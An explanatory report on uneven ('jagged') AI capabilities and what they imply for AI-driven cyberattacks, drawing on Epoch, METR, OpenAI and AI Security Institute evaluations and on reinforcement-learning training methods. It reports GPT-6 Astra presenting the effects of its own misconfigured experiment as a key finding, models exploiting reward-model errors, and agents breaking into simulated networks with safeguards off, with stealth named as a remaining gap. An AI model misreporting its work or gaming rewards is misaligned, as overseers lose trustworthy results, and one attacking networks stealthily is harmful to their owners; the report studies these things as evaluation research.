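# Uneven AI capabilities and cyber risk: expert-level skill, weakness on long or open-ended work, and when AI-driven attacks become practical

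## What uneven capability means, and why a cyberattack tests it

General-purpose AI models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants, can outperform trained specialists on some tasks and fail at others that a careful beginner would manage. Researchers call this a jagged capability profile. How difficult people find a task is a poor guide to whether a model with such a profile will complete it. People are uneven too, but someone who can solve olympiad mathematics problems can nearly always count the objects in a photograph. At the start of 2026, the leading AI systems solved such problems at gold-medal level but still often miscounted objects, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) noted in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence to which more than 100 experts contributed.

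Uneven capability matters for computer security because breaking into an organisation's network and getting something out of it takes many skills, used in the right order over hours or weeks. A gap in any one of them can end the attempt. For years AI models could do individual parts of that work, some very well, but not a whole attack.

### Subject, length and the chance to check

The word "jagged" covers three distinct kinds of unevenness, and a model can improve in one respect without improving in the others.

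The most familiar kind of unevenness is between subjects. Models tend to do best where training data is plentiful. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which models correctly answered 79% of questions about everyday culture in the United States and 12% of those about Ethiopia. Models are also uneven within computer security. By February 2026, large collections of public code had made them good at finding flaws in code, but they still couldn't do the precise numerical reasoning needed to break encryption.

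A system that reliably completes short programming tasks may also fail at a long project made up of them. In February 2026 the best systems succeeded half the time on software tasks that take a person just over two hours, but reached 80% success only on tasks of about 25 minutes. Small surprises cause many of these failures. For example, a pop-up advertisement on a website could make an entire job fail.

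Tasks also differ in how easily their results can be checked. A verifiable task has a quick, automatic test of success, such as whether a program runs correctly or a proof holds. A judgment task, such as writing a memo or a strategy, has no such test, so a person has to read the result and judge it. Developers can train models directly against automatic tests, a method called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Most of the evidence that "reasoning" techniques help comes from mathematics and programming, and experts disagree about how far the gains extend to other work. In one study that Bengio and colleagues describe, an AI agent wrote code that worked, but people then had to put considerable effort into its documentation, formatting and quality before a real project could use it.

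A long task can be easy to check, and a short one can be hard to check. Translating a large program into another programming language is long, but automated tests can check the work throughout. Choosing between two job candidates takes an afternoon, but it takes a year to learn whether the choice was right. Most benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks researchers use to compare models, consist of short problems with automatic scoring, so they tend to show AI at its best.

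### The 2023 experiment behind the phrase

The image of a jagged edge comes from *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2023), a field experiment with management consultants. Its numbers are now dated because they describe GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in the spring of 2023. Boston Consulting Group supplied 758 of its consultants and helped design realistic tasks. Each consultant first did a comparable task without AI, to set a baseline. The researchers then randomly assigned them to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 plus videos and documents on how to use it well.

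About half the consultants, 385 of them, developed and marketed a new shoe through 18 tasks, from brainstorming ideas to drafting a press release. Pretests had shown that GPT-4 could do this sort of work from simple instructions. The other 373 had to tell a chief executive which of a company's brands had the most potential for growth. They received a spreadsheet that looked complete and a set of interview notes, and details in the notes changed the answer. GPT-4, given all the material, reached the wrong conclusion. The peer-reviewed version of *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, which appeared in 2026, gives these averages:

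| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoe tasks completed | 82% | 91% | 93% |
| Time to reach the last shoe task | 84 minutes | 61 minutes | 65 minutes |
| Quality of the shoe work (out of 10) | 4.4 | 5.7 | 5.9 |
| Correct brand recommendation | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60% |
| Coherence of the recommendation (out of 10) | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |

On the shoe project, consultants with AI completed 12.2% more tasks than those without it, worked 25.1% faster and produced work that graders scored about 32% higher. On the brand question, they were 19 percentage points less likely to be right. Yet graders who did not know the correct answer found the AI-assisted recommendations better argued, even when they were wrong. Guidance on using the tool did not help consultants get the brand question right. If anything, those who received it did worse than those who used AI without it, although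 the evidence for that difference is statistically weak.

The experiment included only one task outside the frontier, which the designers built to defeat GPT-4. It shows that such tasks exist inside ordinary professional work and that experienced people fail to recognise them, but not how common they are. It also measured people working with AI rather than AI working alone. It is not a sound basis for guessing which tasks defeat the models of late 2026.

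The idea outlived the numbers. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy used the phrase "jagged intelligence" for uneven performance across tasks, and Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, turned it into a piece of economics. Gans is interested in tasks that look almost identical, where a small change of wording separates an excellent answer from a confidently wrong one. The model places tasks along a line. At scattered points on the line the AI has the right answer, and between them it interpolates. For a task at position $x$ between two such points $a$ and $b$, the expected squared error is

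$$\sigma^2(x) = \frac{(x-a)(b-x)}{b-a}$$

which is zero at either end and largest in the middle of the gap. Wide gaps are therefore dangerous, and users meet them more often than an average suggests. Gans compares the line to a bridge with alternating spans of 2 and 8 metres. The average span is 5 metres, but somebody crossing spends 80% of the walk on the long ones, so the average span underfoot is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. If the points fall at random, the gap around a typical task is on average twice as wide as the average gap. Doubling the number of points halves every gap and leaves that ratio alone, which is one explanation of how benchmark scores can climb while surprising failures persist.

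This model is theoretical and assumes that tasks arrive evenly along the line. Real users learn to avoid the long spans, and Gans shows that a user who can see where those spans are gets value from a tool that would be too risky to use without that knowledge. An attacker inside a network has less freedom to avoid them, because the attack must cross whatever spans lie on the route to its goal.

### Models, agents and scores

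A model is a program that has learned from data to turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. The most capable general-purpose models at a given time are called frontier models. A model on its own only produces output. An agent is a model that can act towards a goal somebody has set. It issues a command or opens a web page, receives the result, and continues towards the goal. Software called a scaffold makes this possible by giving the model tools, some form of memory and a loop in which to work. Every test of an agent therefore tests the model and the scaffold together, and a poor scaffold can make a strong model look weak.

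Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Testers usually set a token budget, a limit on how much text the model may process in one attempt, and report a success rate, the share of attempts that reach the goal. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, describes an April test in which several models attacked a simulated company network with a budget of 100 million tokens per attempt. The full attack took 32 steps, which the institute estimates would take a person about 20 hours. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts, a success rate of 30%, and got through 22 steps on average.

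Those two figures describe the same runs but leave different impressions. The success rate counts an attack that stops one step short as a failure, while the average number of steps can be high for a model that never finishes. The token budget also matters, because Mythos Preview was still making progress as it approached the limit. A failure at 100 million tokens therefore did not establish that the model would have failed with more.

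### An attack as a chain of stages

Security specialists describe an intrusion as an attack chain, the sequence of stages from choosing a target to reaching the attacker's goal. It begins with reconnaissance, in which the attacker gathers information about possible targets and their weak points. The attacker then picks a target, prepares the means of attack, and exploits a weakness to get in. After that, the attacker usually has to keep that access, and often extend it to other machines, for long enough to reach the goal, such as stealing data or destroying systems.

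Technical skill gets an attacker through single stages of an attack, but linking the stages also takes judgment, memory and the ability to recover from errors. The attacker has to decide which openings to pursue and when to give one up. A fact from the first hour, such as which machines exist or what a certain account is allowed to do, may become useful only on the second day, so the attacker needs a reliable record of past findings. Steps also fail constantly for mundane reasons, such as a typo in a command, a machine that doesn't respond or a wrong guess about the network. A competent human then tries something else, but an agent that repeats the failed step, or continues as though it had worked, gets no further, however much it knows about software flaws.

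Scores on hacking puzzles don't reliably show how well an AI could carry out a real attack. The standard puzzle is a capture-the-flag task, which ends when the solver exploits a weakness to find a hidden piece of text. Even expert-level versions test particular skills in isolation, as the AI Security Institute points out, whereas a real attack strings together dozens of steps across several machines and parts of a network.

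An attack also combines the kinds of unevenness in an unusual way. Much of the work is verifiable. For example, an agent learns within seconds whether a login succeeded. That ought to suit models that developers have trained on checkable problems, but the length of an attack makes it harder for them. The agent also has to make judgments, such as which data are worth taking and whether the defenders have noticed anything, without a clear signal from the network. Simulations can leave out much of that judgment. The one the institute used in April had no active defenders and no penalty for actions that would set off an alarm.

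### Where matters stood in February 2026

Bengio and colleagues concluded that AI could help at several stages of an attack but could not reliably carry out a long attack unaided. The evidence that AI could help was strongest for finding software flaws and writing malicious code. In a contest organised by DARPA, the US military's research agency, one AI system working alone found 77% of the flaws that the organisers had planted in real software. Criminal groups and state-backed attackers were already using AI in their operations, but it was hard to establish whether this had made attacks more frequent or severe overall.

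Results varied even among puzzles. One system placed in the top 3% in a capture-the-flag contest for high-school students but solved nothing in a professional one. This contrast is weaker evidence of uneven capability than it seems, because the professional problems were harder and a talented human beginner would get the same results.

The failures on long attacks fit the idea of uneven capability much better. Agents issued irrelevant commands, lost track of what they had already done and found, and failed to recover from simple errors until a person stepped in. None of these failures comes from a lack of hacking knowledge, and a human with half the technical ability would avoid most of them.

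People therefore stayed involved, setting the strategy, dividing the operation into manageable pieces and taking over when the AI system went wrong. In an intrusion that one AI developer reported in November 2025, AI did 80–90% of the work and humans stepped in for the critical decisions. Nobody had reported a real attack that AI carried out alone from start to finish. This is only moderate evidence that none had happened, since a victim may be unable to tell who or what was issuing the commands. Chris Anley, chief scientist at the security company NCC Group, told TechInformed that the lack of fully autonomous attacks "doesn't remove the risk", because attackers were already using AI to mount more attacks with less expertise.

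Test results later in 2026 made part of this assessment out of date. The AI Security Institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that by December two OpenAI models had broken into a better-protected simulated network without human help in every completed run. The safeguards that normally limit harmful use were switched off for these tests.

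## Expert-level results beside failures on ordinary work

In the autumn of 2026, researchers tested GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two OpenAI models that broke into the simulated network, on ordinary office work. Neither did it well enough to replace the people who normally do it. GPT-6 Astra had recently helped improve a mathematical bound that had barely changed in more than a decade, but in the office test it set up an experiment badly and then mistook the effects of its own error for a discovery.

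### What the mathematical results required

Prime numbers become rarer further along the number line, but close pairs keep turning up, and number theorists want to know how close. For more than a decade the best proven answer was that infinitely many pairs of primes lie at most 246 apart. The mathematician Julia Stadlmann recently lowered the figure to 240. According to the company's launch announcement, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model then helped to bring it down to 186. If $p_n$ is the $n$th prime, the result is

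$$\liminf_{n\to\infty}\,(p_{n+1}-p_n)\le 186$$

which means that however far along the line one goes, another gap of 186 or less lies ahead. A second result concerns unusually large gaps. There, Astra improved a term in a bound that nobody had managed to change for more than 80 years.

Both results took specialised knowledge and a long argument that one false step could ruin. Neither required the model to decide what was worth doing, because number theorists had already chosen the questions and knew what an improvement would look like. Anyone with the training can check the proofs line by line. The same is true of a much bigger result, the proof in November 2026 of the Riemann hypothesis, Bernhard Riemann's 1859 statement about how the primes are distributed. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI chief scientist thinks ‘perplexity’ might be the key* that the proof unsettled many people in the AI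 industry.

OpenAI's announcement also contains the other half of the contrast. It gives scores for GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on several kinds of work:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 (research-level mathematics) | 83.0% | 97.6% |
| AutomationBench (professional work) | 18.1% | 41.4% |
| OpenAI's internal data-science tasks | 30.5% | 40.9% |
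| OpenAI's internal design tasks | 47.4% | 50.0% |

Few people could answer even one FrontierMath question, while companies employ many people to do data science and design. Still, the percentages aren't directly comparable, because each test's designers choose its difficulty. A score of 41% could mean that the model is weak or that the test is hard. To tell which, we need to know how well a competent person would do on the same assignment.

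### Epoch AI's test on its own staff's work

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, has tested models on its own employees' work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports the November round, which covered six models. None met the standard that Epoch sets for its employees, even though the six included GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, then the top two models on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index combines results from many benchmarks into one score.

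In the previous round, in October, Epoch gave six models 11 tasks, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The models had to gather context and use tools, as an employee would. Each task had a rubric listing what Epoch would look for in a colleague's work, and the score was the share of items the output met. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand the task over.

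*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leading models in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. Even so, Epoch would have rejected every output or sent it back for revision if a person had submitted it. Hong and colleagues also warn against reading 65% as two-thirds of the way to automation, since the models may have earned their scores on the easier items on each list.

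When planning research, the models proposed promising directions but struggled to turn them into experiments that somebody could run. In a pilot experiment on other AI models, GPT-6 Astra set the token budget too low, and 22% of the runs returned no answer. Astra then presented the missing answers as a key finding about what the tested models could do. For a design task, Epoch supplied many examples of its house style, but Fable 5.1 produced a graph too crammed with information to communicate anything well. An Epoch designer given the same task drew a clean, simple chart.

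These failures don't reflect a lack of technical skill, since running an experiment on a language model is routine for GPT-6 Astra. When a fifth of the runs came back empty, a junior researcher would have suspected the setup first, but the model did not. In general, the models did better on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis than on work that required picking up a pattern from examples or exercising judgment.

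Eleven tasks from one small research group are a narrow sample, and an organisation that studies AI may be harder to please than most. The test's strong point is its grading, because Epoch applied the standard it already used for people and had a practical reason to want the models to pass.

### METR's judgment tasks

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, is best known for measuring the length of tasks that models can complete. Its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added some tasks that were more open-ended. In one, models had to design a new AI evaluation that METR could use in its research, and METR's staff scored the designs. In another, models scored philosophical arguments. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of coverage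 in MIT Technology Review, reports that the staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful and that the models scored arguments less well than people did.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 did best at designing evaluations, and METR rated its performance "borderline above the bar". A year earlier, METR had rated models "clearly below the bar". Nobody found any of the designs useful, which is odd if the model cleared the bar, even narrowly. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) repeats both ratings without saying where the bar sits. The most likely explanation is that the bar marks a competent attempt, and that a design must be better than competent before a research team will spend weeks building it. If so, the models have moved in a year from poor work to passable work, a large change that has not yet saved METR any effort.

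The philosophy task is harder to interpret. It is probably the set of rated conceptual arguments that METR (2026) used in September when it tested Opus 5.5 before release. No experiment can show whether a philosophical argument is good, so the models' judgments have to be compared with people's. A model that disagrees with the raters loses marks whether it misunderstood the argument or noticed something they missed. The result is therefore reasonable evidence that models do not yet judge arguments as thoughtful people do, but weaker evidence that they judge them badly.

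METR acknowledges that such tasks can settle little. There are few of them, and Matt Putz, one of the contributors, told MIT Technology Review that tasks requiring judgment are "much harder to study, and especially to quantify". Tests that need expert staff to read every answer have fewer questions than tests a computer can mark, so trends are slow to establish.

### What OpenAI's employees ask for

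Two days before METR's update, OpenAI published *Research acceleration* (2026), subtitled "The jagged frontier", with figures on how its own researchers use its models. It reported that the models do worse on the tasks OpenAI's employees assign than on METR's original tasks, which are easier to do and to verify. This evidence is valuable because the employees' tasks were work they wanted done rather than tasks designed as a test.

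*AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the models completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without human help. They completed 79% of checks on training runs, the long computations that produce a new model, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference, which is the running of a model once it exists. Computers can test whether inference code runs and measure its speed, so the high failure rate suggests that an automatic test of success isn't enough by itself to put a task within the models' reach.

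These numbers are compatible with a claim the company made two months earlier. In a September post whose main title is also *Research acceleration* (2026), it announced that it had built an automated "research intern" that could carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A system that can sometimes finish a three-day task when the task is clearly defined and a person guides it may still fail more than half of afternoon-long tasks when it works alone. Udinmwen reports that some researchers use up to $23,000 of computing a day on coding agents, so they evidently find the arrangement worth the money.

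### Checking Naam's estimate of the gap

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer and investor Ramez Naam (2026) tried to quantify the difference between benchmarks and real work. He used the time horizon at 80% success, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes four times out of five. He compared the horizon that OpenAI and Google see on their internal work with three estimates based on benchmarks or forecasts. One of the three comes from *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of very fast AI progress.

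| Estimate at 80% success | Multiple of OpenAI's internal horizon | Multiple of Google's internal horizon |
|---|---|---|
| METR horizon inferred from the Epoch index, same model | 33 | 41 |
| METR horizon inferred from the Epoch index, leading models on 1 September | 133 | 177 |
| *AI 2027* scenario | 111 | 114 |

The arithmetic is correct. Naam puts the second estimate at 26.7 hours, or 1,602 minutes. Dividing by 133 gives an internal horizon of about 12 minutes at OpenAI, and dividing by 177 gives about 9 minutes at Google. Multiplying back from the first row implies benchmark horizons of roughly six to seven hours for the companies' own models, which is plausible for models somewhat behind the leaders. Faisal also gives 9 minutes for Google but an "adjusted" 16 minutes for OpenAI, which lowers OpenAI's ratio from 133 to 100.

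The larger multiples compare one company's daily work with the best models anywhere, so they combine the gap between benchmarks and real work with the gap between developers. The first row is the fairer test because it compares each model with itself. Even there, Naam estimated the benchmark figure by converting scores on Epoch's index into the horizon that METR would probably have found, so any error in the conversion directly affects the multiple.

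Requiring 80% success also widens the gap. Suppose one in ten of the tasks employees assign is impossible as stated, because a file is missing or the idea can't work. A model then has to complete 89% of the remaining tasks to reach 80% overall. If one in five were impossible, it would have to complete all the others. Benchmark designers remove such tasks, but employees don't know in advance which ones they are. Naam lists impossible tasks among the objections he answers.

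A rough comparison at 50% success avoids some of this. OpenAI's models complete slightly under half of tasks lasting two to four hours, while METR's horizon for GPT-6 Astra is about a working week, or 40 hours. If METR's figure is for 50% success, as its headline figures usually are, its horizon is 10 to 20 times longer. The gap is probably between tenfold and fortyfold, so the multiples above 100 overstate it.

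Naam also claims that the gap is widening, but there is less evidence for this. The claim depends on one company's results over four months, from June to October, when OpenAI's horizon grew more slowly than forecast. His analysis also uses almost no data from Anthropic, which has not published comparable figures. If Anthropic's models do better on its staff's work, nobody outside the company can tell by how much.

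### Whether the instructions are to blame

All of these failures might be due to how the model was used rather than to the model itself. The person asking may have been vague, left out something that every colleague knows, or run the model in a poor scaffold. A new employee with a two-line brief and no access to the shared drive would also do badly, and nobody would conclude that the employee lacked judgment.

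Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, had early access to Claude Fable 5.2. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026), he describes asking the model to recreate, in an engaging form, a famously punishing literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. The model researched all 35 major works and built a website around them, and Mollick found no major errors. But the first version was a joyless fifteen-week course with tests. When asked to make something beautiful, the model produced a children's game that involved ringing bells. It also gave its own confident readings of the poems' rhythm without considering what Auden had written about them. The model fixed each problem within minutes once Mollick pointed it out, but identified none of them unprompted. Mollick admits that he can't always tell whether such a case is a difference in taste, a bad instruction or a weakness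 in the AI.

The ease of the repairs partly supports the objection. A model that can fix a dull website in minutes could have built a better one from the start, so some of what looks like inability must come from the request. The request is harder to blame when the model already had the information it needed. Epoch's design task came with many examples of the house style, and Fable 5.1 didn't pick up the pattern from them. (The designer presumably knew the style already, so that comparison favours the human.) In the pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra chose the token budget itself and could see the empty runs. A longer brief might have warned it about this mistake, but only if its writer had already foreseen it.

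METR (2026) saw something similar in June, when it tested an earlier Anthropic model, Claude Mythos 5, on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's tests before, but it occasionally misread nuanced instructions. In a separate, more open-ended research task, it chose poor measures of success and gave weight to the wrong information. Choosing what to measure was part of that task, so instructions that specified the measures would have done some of the task for the model.

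The FrontierCode benchmark tests whether a change to a program is good enough for the project to accept. OpenAI ran GPT-6 Astra on it with a message spelling out unwritten rules that a newcomer might not know. The message told the model to follow the project's conventions, reuse existing code, and avoid needless files and unrelated tidying. Astra scored 53.3% on the main set. OpenAI published no score without the message, so its benefit is unknown, but the tasks clearly remained difficult even with it.

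OpenAI's employees are about as well placed as anyone to get good results from its models. They build both the models and the scaffolds around them, know the code they are asking about, and have every reason to improve a tool that fails them. Even so, the models completed 46% of the multi-hour research tasks unaided. Bad prompts and clumsy tools surely explain some of the failures outsiders report, but they are a much less convincing explanation for failures inside OpenAI. They also can't explain why a model would treat its own broken experiment as a finding.

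### Which weaknesses have closed

Some failures that were typical a year or two ago have largely disappeared. Mollick writes that the unevenness of Fable 5.2 is harder to describe because it no longer shows up as simple errors or invented facts. Epoch removed one task, making basic charts, from its test because Fable 5.1 now usually produces an acceptable chart on the first attempt. Epoch has also partly automated chart-making in its daily work. AutomationBench scores more than doubled between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra.

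Scores have risen most on the benchmark introduced in *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025), which gave AI agents real freelance projects that clients had paid professionals to do and counted how often the AI's result was at least as good as the professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, according to Anthropic's announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, which puts Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra at about 21%.

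That result is compatible with Epoch's. The index measures the share of projects completed acceptably, so a model can score 41% by doing some kinds of project well and others badly. Epoch would stop supervising a task only once the model did it to an employee's standard. A model that succeeds two times in five may already be very useful to a client who can check the work and discard the failures, but it is much less useful to someone who has to rely on the work without checking it.

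The remaining weaknesses are narrower than "ordinary work" and harder to fix by supplying more knowledge. The models still have trouble deciding which of several possible aims matters, noticing that their own output is poor when nothing flags it, and doing routine work correctly nearly every time. Design has improved little, at least on OpenAI's internal tasks, where the score rose from 47.4% to 50.0% while other scores jumped. On METR's evaluation-design task, the ratings are improving, but the designs are not yet good enough to use.

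The evidence most relevant to attackers is from the first half of 2026. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) found that the agents AI companies were using internally could finish software projects worth days or weeks of expert time where progress was easy to verify. Its examples included finding software flaws. The same agents were significantly weaker at strategic judgment, stealth and modelling an adversary. Finding a flaw can get an intruder into a network, but staying there unnoticed while somebody is looking depends on these three skills.

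## Why training leaves strong and weak spots

A model can practise finding software flaws many thousands of times, because a computer can confirm each success within seconds. Practising stealth is harder because it requires an opponent who is looking and a way to tell what that opponent noticed. Differences like this in what developers can train probably explain much of the unevenness in current models. Researchers also point to other causes, including skills that people seldom write down, limited memory during a long attempt, and models' weak monitoring of their own mistakes.

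### From attempt to update

Developers first train a language model to predict the next token in an enormous body of text, which gives it wide knowledge and fluent language. In reinforcement learning, the model then attempts tasks, and training strengthens whatever led to good results. Reinforcement learning on verifiable tasks became a major new stage of training in 2025, according to a review by Karpathy that the programmer Simon Willison (2025) quoted.

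DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, described the procedure in detail in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Newer models have far overtaken the ones in that paper, but its training loop is still a clear example:

1. The model receives a question, such as a competition mathematics problem, and writes 16 answers. Some randomness in the choice of tokens makes them differ.
2. A program checks each final answer against the known solution. For programming problems, it runs the code against a set of tests.
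3. The program turns each result into a reward, say 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and compares it with the rewards of the whole group.
4. The training software adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. Answers like the better ones become more likely, and answers like the worse ones less likely.

If $r_i$ is the reward for answer $i$, the comparison gives that answer an "advantage" of

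$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}$$

Suppose four of the 16 answers are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all 16 are wrong, the rewards are identical and the check provides no information for updating the model. A model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts will produce at least one success in only 1.6% of groups of 16. The method therefore works best on tasks the model can already do occasionally. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, notes that verifiable rewards are less noisy than human preferences but that successes may be rare.

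DeepSeek ran the loop for 10,400 steps of 512 attempts each, or more than five million attempts. The model's score on AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers also grew longer, and it began to recheck its reasoning, although DeepSeek had rewarded only correct answers and the required format.

### Why some work gains more than other work

Karpathy listed three conditions for this kind of practice in another post that Willison quoted. The model must be able to start again, make many attempts efficiently, and get an automatic score for each. Mathematics and programming meet all three. So do hacking puzzles, where finding the hidden text proves success and setting up a fresh copy takes almost no effort. *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* (2025) packaged hundreds of these puzzles as a training environment. Agents trained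 on 486 successful attempts then improved by up to 11.6 percentage points, according to *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026).

Finding flaws in real software suits the method too. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes training agents to reproduce known flaws, partly because a public collection holds tens of thousands of confirmed cases, far more than exist for any other security task. The developers rejected an AI judge because its verdict on the same attempt varied between runs.

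A research memo meets none of Karpathy's conditions very well. If a reviewer needed ten minutes for each answer, marking as many answers as DeepSeek used in training would take more than 400 years of full-time work. To avoid this, developers use a reward model, a second AI model trained on human preferences to predict which answers people will like. But the model in training can learn to exploit the reward model's errors and score well with poor answers. For this reason, DeepSeek did not use reward models in its mathematics and programming training. In the final stage of training, it used preference-based rewards only for the last 400 of 1,700 steps.

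Automatic checks have a milder form of the same problem. *What Broke & Why* (2026) gives the example of search questions, where a score based on matching words can reward the wrong passage. In a hacking puzzle, finding the hidden text proves that the agent succeeded, but a reckless solution earns the same reward as a careful one, even though it might set off an alarm in a real network.

Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, tested how far each kind of training carries over. They trained copies of a small model on 5,000 prompts each, changing only the prompts and the source of the reward:

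| Training | Mathematics | Programming | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the base model | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 |
| Mathematics, automatic check | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 |
| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 |
| Conversation, reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 |

The mathematics and programming columns show the percentage of problems solved. The conversation column shows how often an AI judge preferred the model's answers to a reference model's, adjusted for answer length.

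Training with an automatic check improved conversation much less than training on conversation itself, which fits the usual explanation of uneven capability. More surprisingly, the model trained on conversation improved almost as much at mathematics and programming as the model trained with the automatic check, although nothing in its training checked whether an answer was correct. The model trained with the automatic check scored modestly higher on some tests, including the hardest competition problems (14.3% against 11.7%) and a second set of programming tasks (61.1% against 56.4%). Models can therefore be trained on open-ended work, and some of the benefit carries over to other skills.

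The models were small and the runs were short, with about 61,000 attempts each compared with DeepSeek's five million. A reward model that works over a short run may fail over a long one, because the model being trained has more chances to find the reward model's errors. Pleasing chat replies are also much easier to reward than sound research plans.

### Skills that leave few written traces

*Cognitive Dark Matter* (Mineault, Griffiths and Escola, 2026) offers an alternative explanation based on training data. It argues that models learn from the products of human thought and seldom from the thinking behind them. A published proof leaves out the abandoned approaches, and a finished program doesn't show when its author began to doubt a result. The skills the paper lists as missing include monitoring one's own work, changing strategy, continuing to learn, forming new explanations and understanding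 other people.

Mineault and colleagues sorted the 37 benchmarks that three leading developers had used for major models in late 2025 by the most advanced mental function each one tested. Nearly all tested a middle group of functions that includes planning and logical reasoning. Few tested flexibility, social reasoning or self-reflection. Large brain-imaging datasets had a similar gap, concentrating on vision and language, which AI already handles well. The researchers want to collect recordings of eye movements, brain activity and people thinking aloud, and train models on them.

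The benchmark survey is weaker evidence than it looks. The classification it borrowed defines its top group as functions that AI research has rarely explored, so the shortage of benchmarks for that group partly follows from the definition. The survey also can't show whether weak spots come from missing training data or missing rewards, since both tend to be scarce for the same skills. Hacking puzzles can't settle this either, because they come with both automatic checks and many published solutions. *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* (Al-Kaswan, Vízner and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models that newer ones have since overtaken. They did best on common puzzle types and worst where they had to discover something unusual or adapt over a longer attempt, which either the data or the rewards explanation would predict.

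### Memory and the noticing of mistakes

A model's parameters normally stay fixed while it works, so whatever it learns during a long attempt has to remain in the text it can read at one time or in notes that the scaffold saves and brings back. If a note omits a detail that matters later, the agent has effectively forgotten it. Better scaffolds can partly fix this without changing the model.

Long attempts are also harder to learn from. DeepSeek's procedure gives one score to a whole attempt, so when a long attempt succeeds, training reinforces its mistakes as well as its good decisions. Developers can instead reward intermediate steps, a method that the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers, but Mineault and colleagues point out that for most tasks nobody knows what a good intermediate step looks like.

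Mineault and colleagues illustrate weak self-monitoring with a chess exercise. They asked three leading models of late 2025 to build a web page with three chess positions, each winnable in one move. The models wrote competent code for the board and its movable pieces, but most often filled it with impossible positions. The program already used a chess library that could have checked them. Even after repeated feedback, the coding agent Claude Code stuck to the approach that had failed. The researchers expected newer models to fix this particular error, so it may not persist. In a more recent failure of the same kind, GPT-6 Astra misread its own empty runs in Epoch AI's October test.

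DeepSeek's results count against the strongest version of the argument, since its model came to recheck its reasoning without any recordings of human thought. Rewards for correct answers can evidently teach some self-monitoring. They should teach it best where the model loses its reward for a mistake, as in mathematics. Undetected mistakes don't reduce the reward, which may be why the habit carries over poorly to open-ended work. Mineault and colleagues also conclude from the pattern of failures on long tasks that later stages of training have recovered only part of what people can do.

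### A profile of six systems

In *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) tried to measure the abilities that underlie test scores. They gave six Google and OpenAI systems 19,535 questions from 22 existing benchmarks. Two AI raters scored each question from 0 to 5 on how much it demanded of each of 18 abilities. The researchers dropped two abilities on which the raters disagreed and merged the rest into eight.

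They then worked backwards from each system's right and wrong answers. If a system has capability $c_k$ in ability $k$, and a question demands $d_k$, the margin is $m_k=c_k-d_k$. For a question that needs $K$ abilities, the chance of success is

$$P=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},\qquad z=\alpha-\log\left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_k e^{-m_k}\right)$$

where $\alpha$ is a baseline common to all the systems. This formula gives extra weight to the weakest ability. Take a question that needs two abilities, with margins of 3 and −1 and a baseline of zero. A simple average of the margins would imply a 73% chance of success, but the formula gives 42%. Bayesian inference, which updates initial estimates in the light of evidence, then finds the capability levels that best explain the answers, with a range of uncertainty around each.

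Abilities varied more within a system than between systems. Averaged over the six systems, scores ranged from 5.59 for factual knowledge to 0.29 for keeping track of objects out of view, with planning at 1.99. The systems' overall averages ranged only from about 2.6 to 3.7. The strongest system, Gemini 3.1 Pro, stood out most in planning, where it scored 4.25 and the next-best system scored 2.37.

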